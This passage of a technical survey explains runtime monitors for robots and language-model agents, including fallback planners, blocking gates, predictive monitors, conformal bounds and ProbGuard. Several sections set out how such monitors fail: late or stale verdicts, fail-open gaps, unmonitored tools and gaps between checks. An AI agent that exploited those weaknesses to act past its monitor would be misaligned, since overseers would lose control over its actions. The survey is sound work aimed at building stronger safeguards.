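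Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen region within a fixed time after the alarm if a fallback is available at the start, the answer arrives within *K* steps, and the model of the drone's motion is accurate. With their planner, the drone reached the region chosen by the language model in all 500 simulated scenarios. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

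These percentages measure how often the drone reached the chosen region, not whether the language model chose well. In a separate test on written air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 missed 11% of the dangerous anomalies when it reasoned step by step and 35% when it answered immediately.

The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. In the timing tests for the real drone, the object detector and the small language model each took less than 0.03 seconds. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo took an average of 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 took 18.9. Newer models may answer faster, but the guarantee still requires a dependable upper limit on response time. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a simple field test can supply one for typical network delays, though a limit measured on a quiet network may be too short when the network is busy.

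The fast detector also has to flag the problem. If it rates a burning roof as similar enough to earlier scenes, the slow model never assesses the roof.

### Doing the slow work in advance

Much of the reasoning can take place before anything goes wrong. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a successor to the 2024 system. During normal operation, a model that accepts images and text identifies possible fallback locations, such as empty flat roofs, and FORTRESS stores their coordinates. Another model lists general dangers the robot might meet, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature".

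FORTRESS then converts these dangers and descriptions of known safe scenes into vectors. It sets a threshold for each danger based on how similar the safe scenes are to it. After an alarm, an ordinary route planner can use the stored locations and quickly reject any route that passes through a scene too similar to one of the dangers. For example, the robot can treat a ladder as safe but avoid a person standing on one, even if it has no record of an accident involving a ladder.

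Ganai and colleagues compared FORTRESS with asking a reasoning model about each scene on the spot, using balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe scenes. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, FORTRESS scored 0.90 with its best vector model, against 0.87 for the best reasoning model. With the other two vector models it scored only 0.73 and 0.66. A different vector model scored best in each of the three test settings, so a designer would have to test the vector models for each new setting.

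Work done in advance can also go out of date. A roof that was empty when FORTRESS stored its location may have people on it a minute later. The planner can detect this if the robot's cameras cover the roof and the object detector recognises the people.

Monitors for robot arms also include both fast and slow checks. *RC-NF* (2026) reports that monitors built on models for images and text need several seconds, and offers a smaller model that estimates how well the movements of the robot and nearby objects fit normal operation. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), gives the smaller model's response time as under 0.1 seconds. The survey also warns that a collision may happen before the diagnosis meant to prevent it is complete.

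*Foresight* (2026) describes a failure monitor that takes 0.183 seconds per check on a data-centre processor. Turning images and planned actions into features takes up almost all of that time, and the detector that uses them needs less than a thousandth of a second. In the tests, the robot made a new plan every 16 control steps, and the monitor ran once per plan. For an arm that makes 20 control steps a second, this would leave enough time, 0.8 seconds per check. A monitor that had to approve every step would have only 0.05 seconds. But if a failure begins just after a check, the monitor may not check again for 0.8 seconds.

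A delay of several seconds does less harm when the failure is slow. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) pairs a detector of erratic movement with a slower model that uses video to assess whether the robot is making progress. In a test with a robot closing a box, the movement detector caught 99% of the erratic failures. The video model was then needed mainly for slower failures, in which the robot moved smoothly but left the lids open.

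### Checking robot commands on another computer

*Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2024) proposes moving the monitor off the robot. Before carrying out a command, the paper's small two-wheeled robot sends the command, along with its speed and sensor readings, to a *digital twin*, a working computer model of the robot that runs in the cloud. If the command passes the monitors' checks there, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot takes new readings and calculates another command.

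One rule requires the robot's braking distance to be no greater than the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. Another limits how far the robot's speed may fall below the commanded speed, and a third identifies faulty laser readings by comparing each with its neighbours.

The cloud computer can run monitors that would overload the robot, but each command needs a round trip over the network. This robot's top speed is only 0.22 m/s, so it travels at most 11 cm during a half-second delay. At 3 m/s, the same delay would use up 1.5 m of the 2.5 m available in the earlier example.

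Withholding a command may not stop a moving robot, because its motors may continue to follow the previous command. If the withheld command is "brake", waiting for approval makes a collision more likely. A robot that depends on remote approval therefore needs to be able to brake without it, and to stop on its own if approvals no longer arrive.

Betzer and colleagues tested only the speed rule. They drove the robot over a yoga mat with objects underneath, and the monitor raised the commanded speed when the robot fell behind. The mean squared difference between commanded and actual speed fell by 41%, from 0.0017 to 0.0010, which means the typical error fell from about 4.1 to 3.2 centimetres per second. The result shows that a remote monitor can correct a slow robot's speed, but not that it can prevent a collision in time. The researchers leave reducing the delay to future work.

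### When the price changes after approval

Software agents can usually wait for a verdict, but the verdict may be out of date by the time they act. For example, the shopping agent's monitor might approve a purchase at $95, but the price might rise to $120 before the agent clicks "buy".

Engineers call it a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem when the facts an agent or monitor has read can change before the action takes effect. Suppose a price changes at random, once a minute on average. If the action takes effect *g* seconds after the price is read, the chance that the price changes at least once in between is 1 − e^(−*g*/60), which is about 15% for ten seconds and 0.2% for 0.13 seconds.

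Ordinary websites often change like this. Jiang and colleagues cite the Forbes home page, where an advertisement can load late and cover the place the agent was about to click. Rotating panels replace one item with another, the last item in stock sells out, and a one-time login code expires while the agent is still deciding what to type. A slow agent may then request a new code and let that one expire too.

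Their remedy is to check for changes just before acting. When the agent reads a page, the system starts recording changes to the page's structure, text and controls, and to the size of visible elements. It uses notifications built into the browser, so it doesn't have to keep rereading the whole page. Just before the agent clicks, the system checks this record. If nothing relevant has changed, the click goes ahead. Otherwise, the system cancels it and alerts the user.

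The researchers tested the check with one agent on nine pages they had built and five real websites, running each case ten times. They counted a case as a failure if the page change misled the agent even once. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the check and in none with it. A written warning to watch for page changes, used without the check, made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and reduced the gap from around ten seconds of planning to about 0.13 seconds.

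This measure counts a cancelled purchase as a success, so it doesn't show how often the agent finished its task. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can interrupt the agent unnecessarily. The method may also miss a change that never reaches the page. If the shop's database already says $120 but the page still shows $95, the browser can't detect the change. A $100 price limit enforced by the shop itself would prevent that purchase. For web pages in general, Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent attach a condition to an action, then carry out the action only if the condition still holds.

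Gaps also occur between tool calls, when an agent reads something with one tool and acts on it with another. For example, an agent might check a calendar and then book a meeting on the assumption that the calendar has not changed. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) manually reviewed the correct sequence of calls for 66 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and found a possible gap of this kind in 56 of them.

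The researchers tried three remedies. Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of plans with a gap between the two only from 55 to 53. An automatic detector used a language model's judgements about which pairs of tools could create a gap. It found 25% of the gaps in the correct sequences and 14% of those in the agent's own sequences. It used only the tools' descriptions, whereas the researchers had also considered the request and the plan.

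The third remedy combined two tools into one, so that the language model did not have to run between the calls. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all three remedies together, the share of affected runs fell from 12% to 8%. If those percentages cover all 66 tasks, the number of affected runs fell from about eight to five, which is too few to say much about how well the remedies would work elsewhere.

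The combined tool shortened the gap by much more than the other remedies reduced the number of affected runs. But if the second call depends on the result of the first, the combined tool has to include the decision made between them. For example, a tool that reads the price and then always buys would be faster than two separate calls but no safer.

### What a blocking monitor needs

Each of Ferrando's four conditions for safe blocking can fail in practice, as these examples for the shopping agent show:

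| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Every effect passes through the gate | The agent has a second payment tool that nobody connected to the monitor |
| Checks and effects take turns | The monitor checks two $60 payments at once against a $100 budget and approves both |
| The gate rejects every unsafe effect | The monitor's data leave out the delivery charge |
| A rejection or failure stops the action | The monitor crashes and the payment tool carries on without it |

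The second failure can occur even if every price stays the same. Each $60 payment fits within the budget given what the agent has spent so far, but the two together, at $120, exceed it. The gate can avoid this by reserving $60 for the first payment before it checks the second. Recording both payments in the correct order afterwards would not prevent the overspending.

Under Ferrando's distinction between attempts and effects, a rejected payment stays in the log but does not count towards the budget. The monitor should still keep its record of completed payments after a rejection. Suppose the agent has spent $70 of its $100 budget and the monitor rejects a request for another $50. If the monitor then cleared its memory, it would lose the record of the $70 and allow the same request, bringing the total to $120.

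Some requests are hard to classify as successful or failed. If the connection drops just after the agent sends a payment, the shop may or may not have charged the card. A cautious monitor would count the money as spent until it has evidence that the payment failed, but it should treat a required approval as missing until confirmation arrives.

### When the verdict is late

A system needs a rule for what happens if the monitor returns no verdict in time. A *fail-open* system lets the action proceed, while a *fail-closed* system blocks it or takes another preventive measure. A fail-open system can't guarantee that unsafe actions are stopped, because they can proceed whenever the monitor is too slow.

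For a single purchase, the choice can come down to cost. Let *p* be the chance that the request is unsafe, *H* the harm if it is, and *C* the cost of blocking a safe request. Blocking has the lower expected cost if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If 1% of requests with late verdicts are unsafe, allowing an unsafe request costs $500, and needlessly delaying a safe one costs $2, then blocking is better, because allowing these requests costs an average of $5 each and blocking them costs $1.98. The 1% should be estimated from requests whose verdicts were late rather than from all requests, because complicated purchases may take longer to check and also be more likely to break a rule.

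What a robot should do when approval is late depends on the command. It should not speed up without approval, but it should usually brake anyway. The one-second pause in Tempe instead delayed the protective action while the software checked whether the danger was real. Unnecessary braking is also risky, because a following car may not stop in time. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that the NTSB lists for Uber's automated test cars, 25 were rear-end collisions, though those figures don't show how many followed unnecessary braking.

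The software that connects a monitor to an agent adds little delay. In Ferrando's tests of AgenticRV, a guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitor, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. These monitors answered immediately and ran on the same computer as the agent, so the figures exclude the time a real monitor needs to reach its verdict and any network delay. A designer has to measure both before setting a deadline.

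In AgenticRV, a verdict that arrives after the deadline cannot change the decision, but it can still prompt a later response. For instance, if the shopping agent has already paid $120, it could respond to a late verdict by cancelling the order or asking for a refund, though whether it gets the money back depends on the shop.

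## Predicting a violation early enough to prevent it

A monitor that checks only past events may report a problem too late for the robot to stop. *Predictive monitoring* warns earlier by extending the trace with possible futures and checking the specification on the extended trace. For example, if a person is walking towards an aisle crossing, the monitor predicts where the person and the robot could be over the next few seconds and estimates the chance that they will come within 1 m of each other.

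The possible futures can come from a model written by an expert or learned from recorded runs. A monitor can also do without such a model and use a classifier or regression to compute a risk score directly from the trace.

| Source of the prediction | Built from | Output | What can go wrong when conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's model | Knowledge of which events can follow which | A verdict that holds in every future the model allows | Something happens that the expert left out |
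| Learned model | Recorded runs and a chosen list of states | Probability of a violation | Events become more or less frequent |
| Direct classifier or regression | Recorded traces and their outcomes | Risk score | The same observations start to lead to different outcomes |

### Futures that an expert's model allows

An ordinary monitor gives a final verdict only when every conceivable continuation of the trace would lead to the same verdict, including those the robot would never produce. In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) consider only the continuations that an expert's model allows. They tested the method on a simulated rover that measures radiation in a nuclear store. According to the model, the rover always returns to the entrance and aborts its mission after a high reading.

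The monitor could therefore report, two events before the rover aborted, that the mission would not be completed. It also reached a verdict on the rule "a high reading is always followed by an abort" one event early. Without a model, no finite trace can show that this rule is satisfied. The paper also reports that, eight events before the mission ended, the monitor confirmed that the rover had visited every waypoint. This is less impressive, since an ordinary three-valued monitor would also return "satisfied" at the last visit.

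If an event doesn't fit the model, the monitor rejects the trace instead of predicting from a model that no longer applies. But it doesn't detect a change in how often permitted events occur. The method also becomes slow for large models. In a test with densely connected models, checking took about 0.3 milliseconds per event with 10 states and 0.7 seconds with 200. Preparing the 200-state monitor took more than six minutes.

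### Estimating a state that the monitor cannot observe

The rover's model only describes which events are possible. To estimate risk, a monitor also needs the probabilities of those events, and it often can't directly observe the state they depend on. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft approaching a runway that ground vehicles cross. The monitor receives only the camera system's reports, not the vehicles' true positions.

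A hidden Markov model describes such a situation with a list of states, the probability of each transition between states, and the probability of each observation in each state. *Filtering* uses the model to track the probability that the system is currently in each state. At each step, it updates these probabilities using the transition probabilities, multiplies each by the probability that its state would produce the new observation, and rescales them to add up to 1.

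Suppose the model gives a 20% chance that a vehicle is now on the runway. The camera reports a vehicle there with probability 0.9 if there is one and 0.1 if there isn't. After such a report, the probability that the vehicle is on the runway is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

To get the overall risk, the monitor multiplies each state's probability by the chance of a violation from that state and adds the results. If the chance of a collision is 50% with a vehicle on the runway and 2% otherwise, the risk is 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.02, or about 35%.

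### Intervals and the worst-case risk

This calculation treats the transition probabilities as exact, although they are usually estimates from limited data. Skurka and colleagues use an *interval hidden Markov model*, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. The monitor reports the highest risk that any probabilities within these limits could produce.

Their small example has a blue starting state and two orange states, one safe and one forbidden. The monitor can observe the colour but can't tell the orange states apart. The chance of moving from blue to the forbidden state is at most 0.3. The monitor looks one step ahead, so the safe orange state has a risk of 0 and the forbidden one a risk of 1.

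Suppose the monitor observes blue and then orange. If blue always leads to orange, the orange observation adds no information, and the worst-case risk is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

The answer changes if the system can also stay in the blue state. Suppose the chance of staying is anywhere from 0 to 0.4, the chance of moving to the forbidden state is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, and the system otherwise moves to the safe orange state. An orange observation now shows that the system didn't stay blue, so the monitor has to divide the chance of moving to the forbidden state by the total probability of orange.

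| Choice within the intervals | Stay blue | Safe orange | Forbidden orange | Risk after observing orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle values | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |
| Never stays blue | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.30 |
| Worst case | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.50 |

A monitor that used only the middle values would report half the worst-case risk. The table also shows that the worst case depends on the chance of staying blue as well as the highest chance of reaching the forbidden state. For longer traces, Skurka and colleagues convert the search over all permitted choices into a standard problem solvable in polynomial time.

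If the true probabilities lie within the intervals and the list of states is right, the reported risk is never lower than the risk an exact model would give. The intervals come from recorded runs. Each starts wide, and a learning rule narrows it as data arrive. Suppose an interval starts at 0.1 to 0.9 and the rule gives it the same weight as ten observations. If the system then visits the state 90 times and makes the transition 18 times, the new limits are

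(10 × 0.1 + 18) / 100 = 0.19 and (10 × 0.9 + 18) / 100 = 0.27

The interval between the lowest and highest possible risk stays wide for states the system seldom visits, so the learning program collects extra runs where that interval is wide.

### Learned models against direct prediction

Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with two direct methods, a regression program and a neural network with a statistical correction. The tests used simulated aircraft landings, a robot avoiding another robot, and a game of snakes and ladders. They also had the exact model for each test, so they could calculate the best risk estimate the observations allowed.

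In all but one of the tests reported in detail, the interval monitors missed fewer dangerous traces than this best estimate did at every alarm threshold. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the learning program lacked some of the variables that determine the state. The interval monitors raised only slightly more false alarms. The direct methods were less accurate, even though they had as many training runs.

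The comparison favours the interval models in two ways. Their learning program received the list of states and possible transitions and could use the true states in the recorded runs, while the direct methods learned from observations. The neural network method was also designed for systems whose next state is not random. The results therefore show the value of knowing a system's structure, but an engineer without that knowledge can't expect the same advantage.

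The comparison with ordinary hidden Markov models is fairer. In one of the robot tests, an ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, usually by a little, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. In a test built around rarely visited states, some of the ordinary model's underestimates were large. The interval model was slower, however. In another robot test, it needed 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary model and 0.003 for regression.

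Large models remain a problem. On a landing model with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the best possible, and a run on a model twice that size didn't finish within 12 hours. The tests also used the same simulated system for training and operation, so they don't show how well the monitors work when the system changes.

### Conformal prediction step by step

A different approach accepts any predictor, however it works, and measures how wrong it tends to be. *Conformal prediction* turns past errors into a margin that covers a new error with a chosen probability. Here is how it works for the warehouse robot with 99 calibration runs and a 10% error rate:

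1. Collect 99 complete runs that played no part in training the predictor.
2. At the same moment in each run, say after 50 seconds, predict the rest of the run and calculate the predicted robustness, the number that says by how much the run will satisfy the rule.
3. Calculate the true robustness from the complete run and subtract it from the prediction. A positive error means that the predictor was too optimistic.
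4. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest.
5. In operation, subtract this error from each new prediction. If the result is above zero, report that the run will satisfy the rule.

If the robot's predicted robustness is 0.40 m and the 90th smallest error is 0.30 m, the lower bound is 0.10 m and the monitor reports that the robot will keep its distance.

The 90th error is used because the new run's error has a 90% chance of being no larger, provided the new run comes from the same conditions as the 99 calibration runs. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list of all the errors, and in any of the first 90 places it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. This holds however the errors are distributed, and even for a bad predictor, although a bad predictor gives a larger margin.

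The 90% applies to one prediction per run. A monitor that makes a new prediction every second, with a margin calibrated for each second, has at most a 10% chance of a miss each time. The chance of at least one miss during the run can be much higher.

### The cost of allowing for a shift

The argument fails if the new run comes from different conditions, because its error may be more likely to fall near the top of the list. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha et al., 2023) introduced predictive monitors with a larger margin that allows for a limited change in conditions. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025) extended these monitors to groups of robots.

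The shift can be measured by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between any event's probability during calibration and its probability in operation. If the distance is 0.05, a margin that covers 95% of errors during calibration should still cover at least 90% in operation.

The exact formula adds a small correction for the limited number of runs. For an error rate δ, an allowed shift ε and *K* calibration runs, the monitor sorts the calibration errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (*K* + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up. The correction is the use of *K* + 1 instead of *K*. In this example, *K* is 99 and 1 − δ + ε is 0.95, so the monitor takes the error at position 100 × 0.95 = 95.

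| Allowed shift | Position among 99 errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90th |
| 0.05 | 95th |
| 0.09 | 99th |
| 0.10 | No finite bound |

When the shift is 0.10, the formula requires the error in 100th position, but there are only 99 errors. Adding runs doesn't help, because the required position is always one more than the number of runs. A shift of this size could give one run in ten an error larger than any in the calibration data, which would account for the entire 10% error rate allowed.

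A larger margin can change the verdict. If the 95th smallest error in the warehouse example is 0.45 m, the lower bound falls from 0.10 m to −0.05 m, and the monitor no longer reports that the robot will keep its distance.

### Tests with simulated drones

The 2025 experiments simulated a swarm of drones flying among 14 obstacles. The target speed was 6 during calibration and 5.9 in the tests. After 50 time steps, a neural network predicted the drones' paths up to step 120. One rule required a particular drone to avoid the ground and the obstacles and to reach its goal. Another also required it to stay in contact with an observer on the ground, either directly or through other drones.

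The researchers chose a 20% error rate and used 500 calibration runs. They repeated each experiment 50 times with 100 test runs. For the rule about a single drone, they estimated the shift at 0.172. The robust method's bounds held in more than 80% of test runs on average, as intended. For the communication rule with five drones, the robust method reached 80% but ordinary conformal prediction did not.

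Allowing for the small change in speed loosens the monitor's bound. Without an allowance for shift, the monitor would use the 401st smallest of the 500 errors, but with an allowance of 0.172, it has to use the 487th. At a 10% error rate, the same allowance would have left it with no finite bound.

Better predictions make the bounds less cautious. When Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of neural network, the least accurate one had the most cautious bounds. The method can also give a separate bound for each part of a rule, so an operator can find out whether a drone is likely to hit an obstacle or only to miss its goal. These separate bounds were wider than a single bound for the whole rule. With ten drones, the single bound took 0.09 seconds to apply, while the two ways of calculating separate bounds took 0.19 and 7.8 seconds, not counting the time needed to predict the paths.

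### How anyone would know the size of the shift

Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift by comparing prediction errors from the original and changed conditions, which they say they did to validate the method. An operator usually has no runs from the new conditions when the change happens. With a few hundred such runs, the operator could calibrate on them directly and would need no allowance for shift.

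The physical size of a change is a poor guide to how much it shifts the distribution. In a robot-arm experiment from the 2023 paper, a box started at a random point in a square 20 cm wide, and the researchers moved the square by 1 cm along both axes. The old and new squares overlap in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of their area, so the total variation distance between the distributions of starting positions is 0.0975. If the prediction errors shifted by as much, a monitor with a 10% error rate would need at least 399 calibration runs to have any finite bound. The errors can't shift by more than the complete runs do, and they may shift much less if the predictor works equally well from both sets of starting points.

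One option is to measure earlier changes, such as those between day and night shifts or between summer and winter, and allow for the largest. This is reasonable for changes that recur, but it gives no guarantee for one that has not happened before, such as a new floor coating. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating the allowance as an adjustable safety margin, as engineers do when designing controllers for machines they cannot model exactly, but the guarantee then depends on the engineer's judgement.

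A monitor could also report the largest shift under which its verdict would still hold. Suppose the robot's predicted robustness of 0.40 m falls between the 93rd and 94th smallest errors. The verdict "safe" then holds for shifts of up to 0.03. An operator may find it easier to decide whether to trust such a verdict than to choose an allowance in advance.

### Adjusting the error rate during operation

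Adaptive conformal prediction avoids estimating the shift by using feedback. After each prediction, the monitor waits for the outcome and checks whether its bound held. It then updates its working error rate α by

new α = α + γ(0.1 − *miss*)

where *miss* is 1 if the bound failed and 0 if it held, 0.1 is the target rate, and γ is a step size that the designer chooses. A miss lowers α, which makes the next margin larger, and a success raises it slightly. Nine successes undo one miss. With the same 99 calibration errors, the step size makes a large difference:

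| Misses in a row | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | α = 0.100, 90th error | α = 0.100, 90th error |
| 1 | α = 0.091, 91st error | α = 0.055, 95th error |
| 2 | α = 0.082, 92nd error | α = 0.010, 99th error |
| 3 | α = 0.073, 93rd error | α below 0, no finite bound |

With a large step, the monitor reacts quickly to a real change but also overreacts to a few unlucky runs. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches 10% with either step size, whatever the shift, because a monitor with no finite bound can't miss, so α can't keep falling. But a monitor could meet this long-run target and still have bad periods, for example by certifying nothing for an hour and then missing several violations in a few minutes.

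Another method keeps the target error rate at 10% and replaces the oldest calibration errors with recent ones. If conditions change suddenly and every new error is larger than all the old ones, the 90th smallest of 99 errors comes from the new conditions after ten runs. Adjusting α can respond after one run, but any finite bound it produces is an error already in the list. If all the new errors are larger than those, only an infinite bound covers them. A monitor can also adjust the margin directly, for example by adding 9 cm after each miss and subtracting 1 cm after each success. This aims at the same 10% rate and does not limit the margin to past errors.

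All of these methods depend on observing the outcome of each prediction. If the robot brakes after an alarm, nobody learns whether it would have come too close without braking. Feedback also comes only after the event, so the first few misses after a change may be the violations that the monitor was supposed to prevent. Adaptive methods are therefore better suited to frequent predictions with minor consequences, such as where a person will be in half a second, than to rare predictions of serious accidents.

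### A learned chain for language-model agents

Language-model agents also take steps that are each harmless but together lead to danger. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household agent that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. The agent must not leave the stove on unattended for more than ten minutes. An ordinary monitor would report a violation after ten minutes, whereas ProbGuard tries to warn the agent before then.

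ProbGuard first reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. It then counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another. In the stove example, the agent was in the kitchen 184 times with the stove off, and it turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability is 31/184, or 17%. The household version also adds one to the count of every logically possible transition, so that a rare transition doesn't get a probability of zero.

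The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses it to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The warning names the rule and the current state and gives the evidence for the prediction.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old language model. They built each chain from 30 recorded runs per task.

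| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if probability of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop if below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop if below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent if below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs, but it also stopped most of the tasks the agent would have completed. Warnings led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at 0.5. But their effect depends on how the agent responds, and one run in seven was still unsafe.

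Calculating the probability from scratch took 0.43 seconds per decision. Because the chain doesn't change during operation, ProbGuard can calculate the probabilities for all states in advance and look them up, which took less than 0.05 seconds with up to 32 states.

The researchers also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, driving software that doesn't use a language model, where it took about 0.1 seconds per check. It gave a warning before every violation, but the length of the warning has to be read together with the false alarms. The table shows two scenarios that ended in collisions:

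| Threshold | False alarms on safe runs | Warning before first collision | Warning before second collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.34 s | 12.57 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.76 s | 23.02 s |
| 0.7 | 100% | 23.87 s | 38.66 s |

ProbGuard gave its longest warnings at a threshold that also flagged every safe run, so those warnings are weak evidence that it can recognise danger. At the threshold with no false alarms, the warning of 0.34 seconds would be too short for the robot in the earlier timing example, which could take up to 0.65 seconds to start braking.

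The estimates are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to be 95% confident that an estimate of a driving chain's probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true value. They used 30 per scenario and acknowledge that this is too few for a formal guarantee.

### When transition probabilities change

ProbGuard learns its chain before operation and doesn't update it, so its forecasts reflect the recorded runs even if the agent's behavior later changes. Suppose it is unsafe for an agent to leave the kitchen with the stove on. At each step while the stove is on, the agent has a 2% chance of leaving and an 18% chance of turning the stove off, and otherwise stays where it is. The chance that it leaves before turning the stove off is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18), or 10%. If the user starts sending more requests and the chance of leaving rises to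 6% per step, the risk becomes 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. The monitor still reports 10%, so if it is set to intervene when the probability of staying safe falls below 0.8, it will not act, because it calculates that probability as 0.9 when it is actually 0.75.

Small changes in probability can matter even more over many steps. In the driving chains, the car stayed in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, and the probability of moving to another state was often below 0.00001 per step. Over 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of driving, the chance of at least one such move is 9.5% if the probability per step is 0.00001 and 18% if it is 0.00002. A few dozen recorded runs are too few to tell these two probabilities apart reliably.

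An interval model tolerates a change only if the new probability stays within its limits. These limits allow for having too little data, so they become narrower as the training data grow, and a well-trained model has less room for later changes. Continuing to train it during operation helps only slowly. In the earlier example, 90 visits narrowed an interval to between 0.19 and 0.27. Suppose the true probability then jumps to 0.5, and the system makes the transition in 50 of the next 100 visits. The learning rule gives less weight to the old interval when new data contradict it. If this lower weight started at five observations instead of ten, it is now 95, and the new upper limit is

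(95 × 0.27 + 50) / 195 ≈ 0.39

Even after 100 visits under the new conditions, the interval doesn't include the true probability, and the "worst-case" risk can be too low. Limiting the weight of old data would let the interval move faster but would also keep it wider when nothing had changed.

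## Detecting that the environment no longer fits the monitor's model

ProbGuard's forecasts become inaccurate when the agent's behavior changes because nothing compares the stored probabilities with what the agent now does. A second monitor can make that comparison. It reads the same trace but checks the model or assumption behind the first monitor's verdict instead of the safety requirement.

### Checking an assumption directly

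Some assumptions set a limit, and a single observation can show that it has been exceeded. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) describes an early monitor for such a limit. A simulated delivery robot had to be stationary whenever it met an obstacle. A model checker proved that it would be, as long as no obstacle moved faster than 0.2 m/s. During operation, the monitor compared the observed speeds with this limit. If an obstacle within a chosen distance, the reaction radius, exceeded the limit, the robot braked to a stop.

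The proof allowed for the robot's braking distance, the distance an obstacle could cover while the robot braked, and a buffer for data that arrived one step late. An obstacle moving faster than the proof assumed covers more distance during braking, so the monitor can prevent a collision only if it triggers the brakes while the obstacle is still far enough away. In the tests, the robot stopped in time at some obstacle speeds that the proof did not cover, but it still collided when the obstacle was too fast or the reaction radius was too small.

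Finding a broken assumption is therefore useful only if there is time to respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends writing down, for each monitored assumption, the signal, how often it arrives, the rule for raising an alarm, and the response with its deadline. For the warehouse robot, part of such a list could be:

| Assumption | Signal | Alarm rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
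| Nobody moves faster than 2 m/s | Tracked speed, ten times a second | One reliable reading above 2 m/s | Before the robot has to start braking |
| The robot stops within 0.5 m | Wheel sensors, after each stop | One stop longer than 0.5 m | Before the robot next approaches a person |
| Someone crosses aisle 4 in at most 15% of minutes | Camera, once a minute | Statistical test | Before the next route is planned |

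A missing alarm does not prove that an assumption holds, since a failed camera reports no speeds and so triggers no alarm. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore classifies conditions as established, violated or unknown, and treats a condition as unknown when its evidence is missing or stale. The paper also notes that periodic checks alone can't protect an irreversible action if an assumption can fail arbitrarily fast just before it.

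### Why random variation calls for a statistical test

One or two busy minutes in aisle 4 don't contradict the third assumption in the table, so the monitor needs a rule for deciding when a run of observations is too unlikely under that assumption.

In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues use the example of an agent moving along a line of cells. According to its model, a move to the right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and a failed move takes the agent one cell to the left. The model gives a range because its designers estimated the rate, 0.75, from limited data. In the real environment, a wind blows to the right and raises the success rate to 0.95.

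Ten successes in a row would be weak evidence of the wind, since even a success probability of 0.85, the top of the model's range, would produce them with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Applying an ordinary significance test after every move doesn't solve the problem, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Betting against the model

The monitor of Kurečka and colleagues avoids this by making imaginary bets. It starts with $1 and stakes all its money on every move. In the example, a success multiplies the money by 1.1 and a failure multiplies it by 0.4. A bet is *fair* if its average payoff is at most 1 under every probability that the model allows. This bet pays most at a success rate of 0.85, where the average is

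0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

If the model is right, the monitor's wealth does not grow on average. If it grows a lot, the model is probably wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches $1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 0.05, the threshold is $20.

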